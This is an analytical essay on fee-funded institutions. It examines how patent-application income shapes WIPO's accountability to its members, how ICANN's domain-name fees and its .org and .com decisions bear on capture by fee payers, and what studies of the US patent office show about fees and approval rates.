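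The American laws that cost UNESCO 22 per cent of its dues would do WIPO little harm if it admitted Palestine. WIPO would lose 2.3 million francs over two years, compared with 208 million if it lost 22 per cent of its total income. This assumes that the laws would stop only the US government's own contribution, and not the far larger sum in applicants' fees that passes through the US patent office.

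The United States has tested WIPO's protection in a smaller way. In 2012 it emerged that WIPO had sent computers and servers to North Korea's patent office as technical assistance without consulting the UN Security Council's sanctions committee. The committee later found no breach of sanctions, but outside reviewers engaged by WIPO could not understand why it had expected its members to support the shipment. A US House committee asked two WIPO employees to testify, and Francis Gurry, then director general, refused to let them.

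Several people inside WIPO who had raised concerns about its management later said WIPO had retaliated against them. A 2014 US law required the State Department to withhold 15 per cent of the American contribution from any UN agency that failed to protect whistleblowers, and the department applied it to WIPO. At current dues, the withheld amount is about 171,000 Swiss francs a year, or 0.04 per cent of WIPO's spending, so Francis Gurry, then its director general, had little financial reason to care about the penalty.

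Here independence from funders weakened accountability. The complaint was about how WIPO treated its staff and whether it obeyed its members' wishes, and a member ought to be able to press it on both. But the fees were not solely to blame. Gurry responded to the bad publicity by ending the supply of computer hardware and requiring legal review of work in countries under sanctions. Fee income took away the power of one angry member, but the majority still had powers it chose not to use. It could have refused Gurry a second term in 2014, but gave him one.

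### What the members still control

WIPO's staff cannot set its patent fees. The fee schedule is part of the treaty's regulations, and changing it requires three-quarters of the votes cast by the treaty's members. In 2007, developed countries, whose companies file most of the applications, pressed for a lower fee. The members agreed to cut it from 1,400 to 1,330 Swiss francs in July 2008, and it has not changed since. Because Swiss inflation has been low, the fee has lost less of its real value than it would have in most other currencies.

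Members also vote on the budget, and they have used that vote against the management. In 2007 developed countries were trying to remove the director general, Kamil Idris, whose personnel records contained conflicting dates of birth. The budget for 2008–09 failed to get the required two-thirds majority. Under WIPO's treaties the old budget continues when members do not adopt a new one, and applicants kept paying their fees, so WIPO was not short of cash. But the failed vote put political pressure on Idris, because it showed that he had lost the members' confidence. He agreed to leave about a year early, and the members adopted a budget in March 2008.

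WIPO's members again failed to agree on a budget in 2013, partly because they disagreed over where to open offices abroad. Managing IP's *WIPO General Assemblies fail to agree budget* reports that delegates settled the budget at an extra session in December.

Once members have adopted a WIPO budget, the director general may still move money into a sector, up to 5 per cent of that sector's allocation or 1 per cent of the whole budget, whichever is higher. WIPO has also replaced the budget's 31 programmes with eight sectors. Izquierdo's *No Breakthroughs at WIPO* reports that China, Brazil and Canada were among those asking for more detail at a committee meeting in June 2025. The previous month, the committee had asked for explanatory notes on transfers between sectors (WIPO, *List of Decisions Adopted by the Program and Budget Committee*, 2025). These are modest demands, but such reports are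 among the few regular occasions when an organisation that does not need its members' money has to explain itself to them.

#### The quarrel over the Lisbon system

The longest-running dispute about fees among WIPO's members concerns the Lisbon system, one of the organization's smallest activities. The system registers names that tie a product to a place, such as those of many European cheeses and wines. The United States does not belong to it, and American producers regard as ordinary words some of the names that Europeans want to protect. In 2015 the system's 28 members adopted a new treaty, the Geneva Act, that widened its scope. The United States has since campaigned to stop patent and trademark fees from covering Lisbon's losses. In 2017 it also asked that WIPO pay for future treaty conferences only if all WIPO members had agreed to hold them and could take part, according to *WIPO Proposes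 10 Percent Cut In Governments’ Annual Contributions* (Saez, 2017).

WIPO's budget for 2026/27 assumes 80 Lisbon applications a year, but only 23 arrived in 2024. The Lisbon registry's own staff supplied this forecast, while WIPO's chief economist prepares those for patents, trademarks and designs. The US delegation had a fair point when it called the estimate inflated. It wanted Lisbon's budget cut to 3.26 million francs. France replied that nine countries had joined the Geneva Act in two years and needed help to use it. The members left the budget at 3.65 million.

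Lisbon's expected deficit of 3.3 million francs is less than half of one per cent of patent income. The Hague system for designs, which the United States does belong to, will lose nearly seven times as much. American delegates have asked for a study of both systems' finances, but they save their strongest objections for Lisbon. This strongly suggests that they object more to what the money supports than to the subsidy itself. USPTO's *Report on the 2025 WIPO Assemblies* (2025) says the budget improperly redirects patent and trademark money to Lisbon. Here the US patent office is using applicants' interests to argue for its government's trade policy. Some applicants presumably support that policy, but others would gain from registering their own products through Lisbon.

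#### The 2025 dispute over development

The United States broadened its objections in 2025, asking members to delete every reference to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals from the budget and to remove a new Development Acceleration Fund of about 3 million francs. Flynn and Deady, in *Debate shapes over SDGs and voting on the WIPO Budget*, quote its complaint that the goals promoted "soft global governance". At the July meetings its delegate argued that WIPO's mandate was to promote the protection of intellectual property, "not to end poverty, promote good health or provide clean water". Most speakers disagreed, including France, Spain, Brazil, Mexico and the African group.

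Switzerland brokered a compromise. The fund became the "Innovation, Creativity and Development Acceleration Program", and WIPO's staff had to draw up criteria for its projects and report on each project. The references to the goals stayed, but Argentina dissociated itself from them. The United States let the budget pass but formally dissociated itself from the decision.

This is about the best available comparison between fee income and member dues. In the same year, the same American administration was making similar complaints at the UN, where its money mattered, and the UN adopted several measures the administration had asked for. At WIPO, the administration obtained a new name and some reporting rules. A single pair of cases is limited evidence, especially since the two organisations differ in other ways and American demands at the UN were more about spending than wording. But the result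 is what one would expect if fee income protects a body from its largest state funder.

Members can also put pressure on WIPO by blocking consensus, which requires no money and which the organisation's reserves cannot prevent. In 2024 members adopted a treaty that requires patent applicants to disclose the origin of genetic resources used in their inventions. Some members wanted to consider amending the PCT's rules to accommodate it, but the working group responsible could not agree even on whether to discuss the matter, and its work stopped indefinitely in 2025. The head of the American delegation told the July meetings that the PCT must not add disclosure requirements unrelated to patentability.

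Governments also compete hard over who runs WIPO. In 2020 the United States campaigned against a Chinese candidate for director general without using its dues as leverage, and Daren Tang of Singapore won the nomination by 55 votes to 28.

### Dependence on patent applicants

WIPO now depends on patent filings for its income rather than on states. In 2024 applicants filed about 273,900 international patent applications. Huawei, the largest applicant, had roughly 6,600 published that year, followed by Samsung with 4,640 and Qualcomm with 3,848. At the average fee, Huawei's applications bring WIPO about 8.5 million francs a year, more than seven times what the US government owes. That is still under 2 per cent of WIPO's spending, and if Huawei left, WIPO would offset part of the loss by processing fewer applications. Filings are spread widely across applicants, with a concentration index below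 0.01. No single company could do WIPO serious harm by leaving, and any that left would lose a service it finds useful.

Applications are more concentrated when grouped by the applicant's country. China accounted for 70,160 applications in 2024, the United States for 54,087 and Japan for 48,397. With South Korea and Germany, they made up 78 per cent of the total, and the index by country is about 0.15. This matters because, unlike applicants, a state can leave the treaty on six months' notice, and a national office can withhold fees it has collected, though this would break the treaty's rules.

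If the United States left the PCT, WIPO would lose about 69 million francs a year at the average fee, some sixty times the American dues. A formula that members approved in 2007 adjusts the patent budget by about 342 francs for each application above or below the forecast, so WIPO might save 18 million. The remaining gap of 51 million is between 11 and 12 per cent of yearly spending. If the reserve stood at its target, it could cover the gap for more than four years, and after that American leverage would be about 11 per cent. The same calculation for China gives about 15 per cent.

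A threat by the United States to cut off WIPO's patent fees would not be very credible, because American companies would lose a system they rely on and would complain loudly in Washington. The fees protect WIPO mainly because a government cannot cut them off without hurting its own companies. A body with just as many payers would not have this protection if those payers got nothing in return.

The other danger is a general decline in filings. Research budgets fall in recessions, and applications dropped by 1.9 per cent in 2023 before growing by 0.5 per cent in 2024. If filings were 10 per cent below the forecast for 2026/27, WIPO would lose about 72 million francs and save only 19 million. In WIPO's *Report* (2025) of a budget committee meeting, Tang explains that the income forecast allows for part of such a shortfall by using the economists' low case, which leaves a buffer of around 6 per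 cent.

Gurry warned the members about the same weakness in 2018, when patent fees supplied 75 per cent of revenue, and said he hoped for growth in trademarks and designs. Eight years later, the patent share is 76 per cent, and the trademark share has risen only from about 17 per cent to 18. An organisation with one very profitable service will find it hard to diversify, because it probably has nothing else to sell that equally wealthy customers would value as much.

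State contributions could have provided some balance, but Tang told the committee that WIPO had not raised them in more than 25 years and did not expect to. In 2017 Gurry proposed cutting them by 10 per cent. Indonesia, Pakistan and the United States asked why, and the reduction evidently did not last, since contributions are now higher than the 31.3 million francs he proposed. Governments rarely question a cut in what they owe, so perhaps some of them thought that a member paying almost nothing would find it harder to insist on being heard.

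Governments also give WIPO earmarked money through trust funds. WIPO expects to receive about 20 million francs this way in 2026/27, most of it from Japan. This money is outside the main budget and equals more than half of all assessed contributions. Donors can therefore still get particular projects done at WIPO by paying for them, although the organisation can afford to refuse.

#### Who pays for development

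WIPO plans to spend 207.0 million of its 885.1 million francs, or 23 per cent, on development. This covers training, legal advice, software for patent offices and similar help for poorer countries. State contributions would pay for only a sixth of this spending. The patent union funds 76.6 million of the 85.5 million francs budgeted for regional and national development, the sector with the largest share of this work. In effect, companies such as Huawei, Samsung and Qualcomm subsidise patent offices and inventors in poorer countries, and no parliament has to approve the money each year.

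For the recipients, this funding is far more dependable than aid. WIPO's development budget grew by 24 million francs in a year when the United States was cutting aid almost everywhere else. But applicants' governments have noticed who pays. In July 2025 South Korea, a large source of applications, welcomed the budget while asking WIPO to safeguard the interests of all stakeholders, "including major users" of its registration systems. Companies have no vote at WIPO, so their best way to resist a subsidy is through a national delegation such as South Korea's.

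### Does WIPO favour patent holders?

In 2004 hundreds of scientists, campaigners and others signed the Geneva Declaration on the Future of WIPO, which accused the organisation of expanding monopoly rights with too little regard for the consequences. Argentina and Brazil led a campaign that year for a "development agenda", and WIPO's members adopted 45 recommendations in 2007. Some critics blame the fees for WIPO's support for expanding these rights, because it earns three-quarters of its income from patent applications and so has a reason to favour more of them.

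There is some evidence for this in WIPO's own plans. WIPO lists falling applications as a threat to its finances, and its response includes targeted marketing. It has budgeted 22.9 million francs for promoting its registration systems, and its stated priorities include outreach that will "drive growth and revenue". Much of its development work also teaches countries to use intellectual property. Tang told the budget committee that WIPO was "not in the business of giving handouts" and aimed to help developing countries raise their standards and build systems in which intellectual property could thrive. A country might be better off with weaker patents on medicines or seeds, but an adviser funded by patent fees may be reluctant to say so. National patent offices that keep their fees face a related temptation when they decide whether to grant patents.

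Industry also has good access to WIPO. In 2025 the members admitted several business groups as observers, including the International Intellectual Property Alliance, which represents copyright industries and helps lead a new WIPO Industry Coalition. Observers can speak and lobby but cannot vote, and WIPO also admits groups that campaign against stronger patents.

The main reply, that WIPO is doing what its founders told it to do, is weaker than it looks. Its 1967 convention does make promoting the protection of intellectual property its first objective, and it predates the first PCT application by eleven years. If the mandate favours rights holders, fees cannot have caused the bias, and removing them would not cure it. An objection to the mandate is a complaint about the governments that wrote it. But when WIPO became a UN agency in 1974, it also took on responsibility for helping to transfer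 technology to developing countries, and its income gives it no comparable reason to pursue that.

The decisions themselves are mixed. WIPO's members adopted a treaty in 2013 that creates copyright exceptions for blind readers, and in 2024 they adopted the treaty on genetic resources, which adds to the burdens of some patent applicants. An organisation that simply obeyed its customers would have produced neither. But *Building Up a Balanced Global Intellectual Property System* (South Centre, 2025) points out that exceptions for libraries, schools and researchers have been on the agenda of WIPO's copyright committee since 2004 without producing a treaty. The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, also argues that these countries have too few of the 53 seats on the budget committee. Here too the obstacle is other governments. Copyright also brings WIPO almost no fee income,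 so patent money cannot easily explain the deadlock over copyright exceptions.

Fee-payer capture therefore seems a poor explanation for how member states vote at WIPO. It may better explain the behavior of the staff, who choose what to promote and what advice to give, and whose jobs depend on a steady supply of applications. This influence would be hard to detect, because advice to strengthen patent protection looks the same whether an official believes in it or wants to protect next year's fee income.

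## ICANN and its domain name fees

ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, keeps internet addresses consistent, so that a name such as wikipedia.org leads to the same place from any country. It decides which endings, such as .com and .org, appear in the shared directory that computers consult, and it signs contracts with the organisations that run most of these endings. It also gives blocks of numerical addresses to five regional bodies. ICANN is a private non-profit corporation, founded in California in 1998. Unlike WIPO, it has no treaty or member states, and governments take part through a committee that advises its board. Until 2016 it did its central technical work under a contract with the US Department of Commerce.

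Governments owe ICANN no dues that they could withhold. About 98 per cent of its operating income comes from companies in the domain name business, and ICANN writes and enforces the contracts under which those companies trade. This makes it a good case for examining whether fee-funded bodies tend to be captured by those who pay the fees.

### The fees on one domain name

A bakery that registers a .com name for a year, known as the registrant, buys the name from a registrar, a retailer such as GoDaddy that ICANN has accredited. The registrar pays the registry, which keeps the master list of all names with a given ending. For .com, the registry is Verisign, a listed American company, and the registrar pays it $10.26, the wholesale price Verisign set in September 2024. The registrar also owes ICANN 20 cents, and Verisign owes ICANN 25.75 cents out of the $10.26, so ICANN receives just under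 46 cents for each year of the registration.

Registrars typically add their 20-cent ICANN fee to the customer's bill, where some people call it the "ICANN tax", according to *Registrars agree to higher ICANN fees* (Murphy, 2025). The customer probably bears most of the cost but has no say in the rate.

Registries and registrars also pay fixed charges. ICANN's budget for 2025–26 lists a fee of $6,437.50 a quarter for each domain ending a registry runs and $4,000 a year for each registrar's accreditation (ICANN, 2025). Registrars also share a charge of $3.8 million a year, with a two-thirds discount for small ones. Registries for newer endings owe the transaction fee only once they have 50,000 names, according to Domain Incite's *ICANN spends $5 million more than planned in first fiscal half*.

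These charges most resemble licence fees, although they rise with sales like a levy. No statute requires anyone to pay them. ICANN can enforce them because it controls the directory, and a registry that lost its contract would soon have nothing to sell.

ICANN's financial year runs from July to June. BTW Media, a trade publication, gives the figures below from the 2026–27 budget, which assumes 244.4 million transactions. Each transaction is one year of a new registration, a renewal or a transfer.

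| Income in the 2026–27 budget | Millions of dollars | Basis of payment |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction fees | 116.8 | Contract, per name per year |
| Registries' fixed fees | 28.6 | Contract, per ending |
| Registrars' accreditation, application and shared fees | 16.6 | Contract |
| Country-code registries | 2.1 | Voluntary |
| Regional address bodies | 0.8 | Agreed contribution |
| Sponsorship and other | 0.2 | Voluntary |
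| Total | 165.1 | |

Country-code registries, which run endings such as .uk and .de, pay ICANN voluntarily. They do not owe their position to a fee-bearing ICANN contract, so ICANN can only suggest an amount. Its latest suggested scale would raise $4.7 million from 306 country-code endings. In the most recent year reported by Domain Incite, only 109 gave anything, and some registries, including those of the UK, Israel and Russia, had reduced or ended their payments. The Belgian registry cut its contribution from $75,000 to $25,000 in protest at what it called ICANN's "mission creep" and its handling of European privacy law. The cut was about 0.03 per cent of ICANN's income. These registries benefit from ICANN's work much as Verisign does, so most of the difference in what they pay must be due to the contracts.

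The regional address bodies pay less than half of one per cent of ICANN's budget, yet they have considerable power over its work on numerical addresses. According to BTW Media, a 2016 agreement lets them choose another operator for that service if the agreement ends. Worldwide policies for numerical addresses also need the consent of all five regions. These rights protect the regional bodies and do not depend on what they pay.

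### How much ICANN depends on Verisign

Verisign's *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026) reports that the company incurred $47.8 million in registry fees in 2025, mostly for .com. ICANN's total income in the year to June 2026 was $174.4 million, according to Domain Brief's *ICANN nimmt mehr ein und gibt für das gTLD-Programm 39 Millionen Dollar*, so Verisign supplied about 27 per cent of it. ICANN's accounts have tended to show several million dollars more from Verisign than Verisign's accounts do, so the true share may be nearer 30 per cent. Verisign's share was over a third in 2021–22.

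One registry and one registrar together supplied 38 per cent of ICANN's income in 2025–26. The audited accounts omit their names, but they are almost certainly Verisign and GoDaddy, in which case GoDaddy's share was between 8 and 11 per cent. Those two shares alone give a concentration index of about 0.09, and the index can be no higher than about 0.15 if nobody else paid more than GoDaddy. ICANN's income is therefore at least nine times as concentrated as WIPO's income from patent applicants, and about as concentrated as if it came from seven to eleven equal payers.

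Verisign could not easily pressure ICANN by withholding these fees. ICANN had $222 million in its reserve at the end of April 2026, according to its *Finance and Planning Update* (2026). That would replace Verisign's fees for more than four years. Verisign would also be breaking the contract behind most of its business, risking more than $1 billion a year to save about $50 million. Verisign (2026) reported operating income of $296 million in the second quarter of 2026 alone.

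In May 2026 ICANN's board set a target for the reserve of 16 months' spending and a maximum of 21 months', after several groups commenting on the plans had worried that the balance might grow too large. The commenters included the associations of registries and registrars, whose members pay ICANN's fees and so have a reason to prefer lower fees to larger savings. Even with a 21-month ceiling, ICANN is still far better protected than the UN.

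In 2004 Verisign was suing ICANN for blocking several of its new services. Wagner (2004) reported in *Registrars End Budget Holdout* that ICANN's legal costs that year ran 300 per cent over budget. ICANN's entire budget was only $15.8 million. The two sides settled with a new .com contract in 2006, which let Verisign raise prices by up to 7 per cent in four of every six years and gave it a strong presumption of renewal. ICANN has not put .com out to competitive tender since. A small organisation may therefore be more vulnerable to a rich payer's lawsuit than to its refusal to pay.

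### When registrations fall

ICANN charges fees per domain name, so its income rises and falls with the domain market. Verisign repeatedly lowered its sales forecasts during 2022–23, and ICANN missed its income target by $2 million. Income then stayed flat while costs rose. Facing a deficit in 2023–24, ICANN dismissed staff in May 2024, froze pay and began a programme to save about $10 million a year.

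ICANN also raised registries' charges by 3 per cent in January 2025, under a contract clause that lets it adjust them for inflation. In July 2025 it ended a 10 per cent discount that registrars had received since 2010, which raised their transaction fee from 18 to 20 cents and their shared charge from $3.42 million to $3.8 million. ICANN said the increases would only offset inflation and would not pay for new activities.

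By then the market was already recovering, as transactions had unexpectedly begun to rise in the first half of 2025 (Murphy, 2026, *Happy new year expected for domain industry, says ICANN*). ICANN had budgeted for 33.1 million transactions in newer domain endings in 2025–26, but by December it expected 43.1 million. It also raised its forecast for older endings such as .com from 179.8 million to 187.5 million. Operating income grew from $150 million in 2023–24 to a forecast of at least $169 million in 2025–26. ICANN estimated that higher fees accounted for only about $6 million of the 2025–26 total.

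ICANN finished 2025–26 with an operating surplus of $18.4 million, about three times what the fee rises brought in. With hindsight, it could have managed without the rises, though its forecasters had little reason to expect such a strong recovery. It has kept the new rates and plans no increase in 2026–27, but expects to need one from January 2029.

Charging by the name gives ICANN a financial interest in sales it may need to police. Domain Incite observes that a spammer who registers a thousand names brings ICANN as much as a thousand small businesses do, and ICANN is also responsible for policing the registrars that sell to spammers. Fixed fees create a similar conflict. Gname, a Singaporean registrar, bought 150 additional accreditations to improve its chances of catching names as they expired. At $4,000 each, these bring ICANN $600,000 a year. Strict enforcement could therefore cost ICANN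 money, and its managers can know that without anyone complaining, though this does not prove that ICANN has been lenient.

#### Application fees and auction money

Anyone who wants to run a new domain ending must apply to ICANN and pay for the evaluation. Applicants in the 2012 round paid $308 million after refunds, according to ICANN (2026). ICANN spent $266 million on that round and has used another $41 million to prepare the next one, so the 2012 applicants helped pay for a process that may create competitors for them.

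The next round opened in April 2026 at $227,000 per application. Domain Brief's *Die Bewerbungsgebühren lassen ICANNs Mittel auf 890 Millionen Dollar steigen* reports that the new fees helped lift the funds ICANN manages to $890 million by the end of September. That total overstates ICANN's wealth, because about $359 million of it is payment for evaluations ICANN has yet to carry out, which it records as a liability. ICANN will also return about $24,000 to each applicant that paid in full, and CircleID's *ICANN to Refund About $24,000 per Full-Fee New gTLD Application* estimates that refunds could approach $38 million. Refunding surplus fees makes it harder for a body to profit from encouraging applications.

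Once live, a thousand new domain endings would bring ICANN nearly $26 million a year in fixed fees at current rates, about half of what Verisign, its largest payer, pays. Expansion would make ICANN less dependent on Verisign, but it also gives ICANN a financial reason to approve endings that few people may want.

When several applicants in the 2012 round wanted the same domain ending and could not agree among themselves, ICANN auctioned it. The proceeds stood at $238.5 million in June 2026. More than half came from the 2016 auction of .web, which Nu Dotco won with a bid of $135 million. Verisign financed the bid so that it could take over the ending afterwards. ICANN keeps the proceeds in a separate fund, mainly for grants, which has kept it from becoming dependent on such windfalls. It has been slow to give out the grants, and by March 2026 it had paid $5.2 million of the $10 million it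 had awarded. It has also moved $7 million to help poorer applicants in the current round.

### The registrars' vote

Unlike most fee-payers elsewhere, registrars have the right to approve the variable part of their fees each year, under section 3.9.2 of their accreditation agreement. This part consists of the transaction fee and the shared charge. ICANN's board first sets the rates. Approval requires the support of registrars that together pay two-thirds of all registrar-level fees, so a large registrar's vote counts far more than a small one's, and not voting has the same effect as voting no.

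The vote on the 2026–27 rates closed on 10 July 2026. Votenet Solutions' *Certification of Results and Audit Report on Activity and Integrity* (2026) gives the result, weighted by fees, as 73.10 per cent in favour and 0.68 per cent against, with 26.22 per cent not voting. Despite so little opposition, the fees cleared the approval threshold by only about six points. GoDaddy probably pays between a fifth and a little over a quarter of all registrar fees, so if it voted yes, the fees would have failed without its support.

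A refusal would achieve less than this suggests, because registrars can embarrass ICANN by voting no but can't cut off its funding. Fessenden (2026), an ICANN vice president, told registrars in the ballot letter that ICANN would then bill the registries for the same fees, and the registries could collect the money from registrars. Registrars would receive bills from many registries instead of one from ICANN, and they would have annoyed everyone involved.

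Registrars had more leverage in 2004, when they were to supply $11.4 million of ICANN's $15.8 million budget. ICANN adopted the budget in July without enough registrar support, and the holdout lasted nearly three months. Many of the larger registrars backed the fees, but 76 small ones, with about 10 per cent of the voting power, objected that charges of that size went against ICANN's mandate to promote globalisation and competition. ICANN agreed to freeze the transaction fee at 25 cents and the shared charge at $3.8 million for three years, and to use any excess income to lower the shared charge and build up its reserve. The vote passed in October, when Network Solutions, a large registrar, gave its support. By then ICANN had also let registrars spread their payments on multi-year registrations, which was valuable to Network Solutions because it sold 100-year registrations.

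The promise was only a statement of "sincere intention", and ICANN could have dropped it the next year. Yet more than two decades later the transaction fee is 20 cents, the shared charge is still $3.8 million and accreditation still costs $4,000, although American prices have risen by around 70 per cent. The vote may have helped to hold the rates down, but growth in registrations probably did more, because it increased ICANN's budget tenfold without higher rates. Any influence the vote gives the companies is over what they pay, and that does not by itself corrupt a body's other decisions.

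### The Empowered Community

A different group, the Empowered Community, controls spending. ICANN's rules created it when the US government gave up its oversight in 2016. Its five member groups represent generic names such as .com, country-code registries, the regional address bodies, governments and individual internet users. Acting together, they can reject the board's budget, block changes to ICANN's basic rules or remove directors.

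After the board approves a budget, any of the five groups has 21 days to petition against it and another seven to find support from a second group. Rejecting the budget then requires the support of four groups and no more than one objection. Registries and registrars share the generic-names group with businesses, trademark owners and non-commercial users, so they cannot reject a budget alone. They also jointly choose only one of the 16 voting directors. The companies that supply nearly all the money therefore have few formal votes, which is probably the most useful feature of ICANN's design for preventing capture by fee payers.

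If the community rejected a budget, ICANN would switch to a caretaker budget. It would stop advertising new posts, cut spending on travel and outside services by 10 per cent and leave out the disputed item where it could. Companies would keep paying their fees. The community can therefore object to particular spending without putting the domain name system at risk, though it has never rejected a budget. Its power to reject budgets does not extend to ICANN's contracts with registries, which determine how much the largest fee payers can earn.

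### Three decisions that mattered to registries

The best place to look for capture is in decisions worth far more to a registry than the fees it pays ICANN. ICANN made three such decisions in less than a year. The first to arise concerned the price of .org names.

#### The removal of the .org price caps

The Public Interest Registry runs .org, the domain ending that charities and campaign groups often choose. It is a non-profit controlled by another non-profit, the Internet Society. Until 2019 its contract limited increases in its wholesale price, then just under $10 a name, to 10 per cent a year. The contract was due for renewal that June, and ICANN proposed to remove the cap. There were about ten million .org names, so each $1 increase in the price would cost registrants about $10 million a year.

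ICANN received more than 3,200 comments, nearly all against removing the price cap on .org. Many came from non-profit groups, which cannot easily abandon an address that their supporters know. ICANN replied that the new contract would match the standard one for newer domain endings, that hundreds of other endings now competed with .org, and that registrants would get six months' notice of any increase and could lock in the old price for up to ten years. On 30 June 2019, it signed the contract without the cap.

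Namecheap, a large registrar, challenged the removal of price caps on .org before an independent review panel, which hears complaints that ICANN has broken its own rules. In December 2022 the panel found that ICANN had breached its commitments to openness because its board had dealt with the matter in private and left the final step to staff. The panel recommended that ICANN look further into whether .org needed price caps, but it did not restore them.

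The decision favoured a company that pays ICANN over the people who ultimately bear the cost, as fee-payer capture would, but ICANN's financial incentives fit that explanation less well. ICANN receives the same fee for a .org name whatever its price, and it loses income if higher prices put buyers off. Namecheap and other registrars also pay fees, and they were on the losing side. A simpler explanation is that ICANN did not want to act as a price regulator and preferred one standard contract. ICANN still failed to protect registrants, but removing the fees might not have prevented that.

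#### Verisign's .com prices and its extra payments

The .com case involved far more money. The US government froze the wholesale price at $7.85 in 2012. In 2018 the Commerce Department, which has its own agreement with Verisign, decided to allow rises of up to 7 per cent in each of the last four years of every six-year period. Verisign still needed a matching change to its contract with ICANN. In January 2020 ICANN published the proposed change together with Verisign's promise to pay it an extra $20 million over five years for work on the security and stability of the domain name system.

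About 9,000 comments followed, most hostile. Domain investors and registrars, who would pay the higher prices, were prominent among the objectors. Some thought the $20 million looked like a payment for ICANN's consent. ICANN answered that it was not a price regulator and deferred to the American authorities, who had already settled the matter. It also said the money would support work within its mission. The board went ahead in March 2020.

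Verisign used all four increases, and by September 2024 the price was $10.26. The extra $2.41 is worth about $370 million a year across roughly 155 million names. ICANN was getting $4 million a year from the side agreement, around one per cent of Verisign's extra revenue.

This is the strongest evidence of fee-payer capture at ICANN, because the largest payer offered new money in the same package as a change it wanted. However, the Commerce Department had made the important decision more than a year earlier, without any payment to ICANN, and ICANN might well have agreed without the money. Later events also suggest this. The additional payments ended in December 2025 and do not appear in the 2026–27 budget, while Verisign's contract now runs to November 2030 and its right to raise prices continues. If ICANN was selling its consent, it accepted a very low price and then gave its next consent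 for nothing. Even so, it should not have accepted the money, which was worth less than 3 per cent of its annual income and gave thousands of people a reasonable ground for suspicion.

#### The attempted sale of the .org registry

In November 2019, less than five months after the price cap was removed, the Internet Society announced that it would sell the Public Interest Registry to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm, for $1.135 billion. Fadi Chehadé, a former chief executive of ICANN, was advising Ethos. Under the contract for .org, the change of control required ICANN's approval.

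Hundreds of non-profit organisations campaigned against the sale, and several members of the US Congress questioned it. They feared higher prices and pressure on groups that governments or companies disliked. Ethos offered to limit price rises to an average of 10 per cent a year for eight years and to set up a council to protect free expression. On 15 April 2020 California's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, who supervises non-profit corporations in the state, urged ICANN in a letter to reject the deal and hinted at action if it did not. ICANN's board refused consent on 30 April. It objected to replacing a non-profit with a company answerable to investors, to the $360 million of debt the registry would have had to carry, and to the lack of a convincing plan to protect .org's users.

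A registry that pays ICANN fees badly wanted this approval and did not get it, even though a former ICANN chief executive was on the buyer's side. This counts against any simple theory that registries control ICANN. It is weaker evidence that ICANN is independent in general. Thousands of comments had not changed its decisions on .org or .com prices, and the one time it did refuse a registry, the attorney general of the state where it is incorporated, who had legal power over it, had just intervened. The board had serious reasons for refusing and might have done so without the intervention. But fee income gave ICANN no protection from the attorney general, and in this case .org's users were probably better off as a result.

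## How regulators treat the firms that pay them

ICANN makes too few large decisions for anyone to test statistically whether fees influence them. National regulators offer better evidence. A patent office or a bank supervisor makes thousands of similar decisions, so researchers can compare how it treats firms that bring in more money with how it treats the others.

Fees could make a regulator lenient in at least four ways. The regulator may earn more by approving something than by refusing it. Firms may be able to move to a rival regulator and take their fees with them. An industry that negotiates its fees may ask for favourable terms in return. A regulator set up to oversee a new industry may have little income of its own until that industry starts. The evidence is strongest for the first of these and weakest for the last.

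### Income that rises with approvals

Until 1991, user fees covered about half the costs of the US Patent and Trademark Office. Congress then raised the fees by about 70 per cent and made the office depend on them for almost all its funding.

Many of these fees fall due only if the office grants a patent. *Does Agency Funding Affect Decisionmaking?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2013) reports that in 2011 examining an application cost the office about $3,600, of which a large company paid $1,090. If the office granted the patent, the company paid another $1,510 at once, then $980, $2,480 and $4,110 over the next 12 years to keep the patent in force. Small firms, individuals and non-profits paid half as much. Refusing a large company's application therefore lost the office about $2,500, while granting it brought in up to $9,080 more, or about $5,700 at average renewal rates. Issuing and maintaining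 a patent costs the office very little, so nearly all of that money was available for other work.

Frakes and Wasserman compared fields of technology, because a rise in the total number of patents after 1991 could have come from a change in the quality of applications rather than from the patent office's need for money. Before the reform, owners of semiconductor patents paid the first renewal fee about 94 per cent of the time, while owners of patents on amusement devices paid it 62 per cent of the time, so an office that needed money had more reason to grant semiconductor patents. The researchers sorted applications into 37 fields and compared how each field's grant rate changed after 1991. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes permanent differences between fields and anything that affected all of them equally.

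After the reform, if one field's renewal rate was 10 percentage points higher than another's, its grant rate rose by 5.9 points relative to the other. The grant rate in the quarter of fields with the highest renewal rates rose by 6.8 points relative to the quarter with the lowest. The rate for large companies rose by 6.4 points relative to that for small applicants, who paid half the fees. These effects are substantial, given that the office granted about 70 per cent of applications overall. The fields had not begun to diverge before 1991, so the study is less likely to have picked up an existing trend.

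The effect of renewal rates was larger when the patent office was short of money. Frakes and Wasserman scored the office's finances by comparing its income from granted patents with the cost of examining its backlog. They estimated that improving this score by a quarter from its average would roughly halve the effect. The office seems to have relaxed its standards when it could not otherwise pay for its work, and Frakes and Wasserman conclude that managers were not trying to enlarge their budget for its own sake.

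Congress accidentally created another test when, for years after 1991, it let the office spend only part of the fees it collected and used the rest for other programmes. In 2002, for example, the office could not spend about $304 million of that year's fees. The reform's benefit to large companies was about 3 points in years when Congress diverted fees, compared with 12 in other years. This is plausible because an office that cannot keep extra money has less reason to earn it. But most of the diversion took place before 2004, so other differences between the earlier and later years may explain part of the change. When the researchers analysed fee diversion and the financial score together, the score no longer had a clear effect on the comparison between fields, though it still affected the comparison between large and small applicants.

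The study measures relative grant rates, so it does not show how many patents the office should have refused. It also does not show how a budget problem comes to influence individual examiners' decisions, and other scholars doubt that managers have much control over those decisions.

*Does the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office Grant Too Many Bad Patents?* (2015), by the same two researchers, offers a rival explanation. American applicants can refile after a rejection as often as they like, and repeat filings made up close to 40 per cent of a backlog of more than 600,000 applications. Granting a patent early removes much of the reason to refile. Using records of over 4.7 million applications, the researchers found that when resources ran short, the office became relatively more generous in fields where applicants often refile, such as software and medical instruments. A shortage of staff time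 can therefore push an office towards approval even if approval earns it nothing, and this may account for some of the effect in the earlier study. A shortage of time alone less easily explains why an office would favour large companies over small ones.

As a remedy, Frakes and Wasserman proposed charging more for examination and nothing for the grant (Hamilton Project, 2023). In testimony to the US Senate, Wasserman argued for keeping renewal fees, because anyone can use a patented invention for free once its owner stops paying them, but she wanted to separate that income from the patent office's funding.

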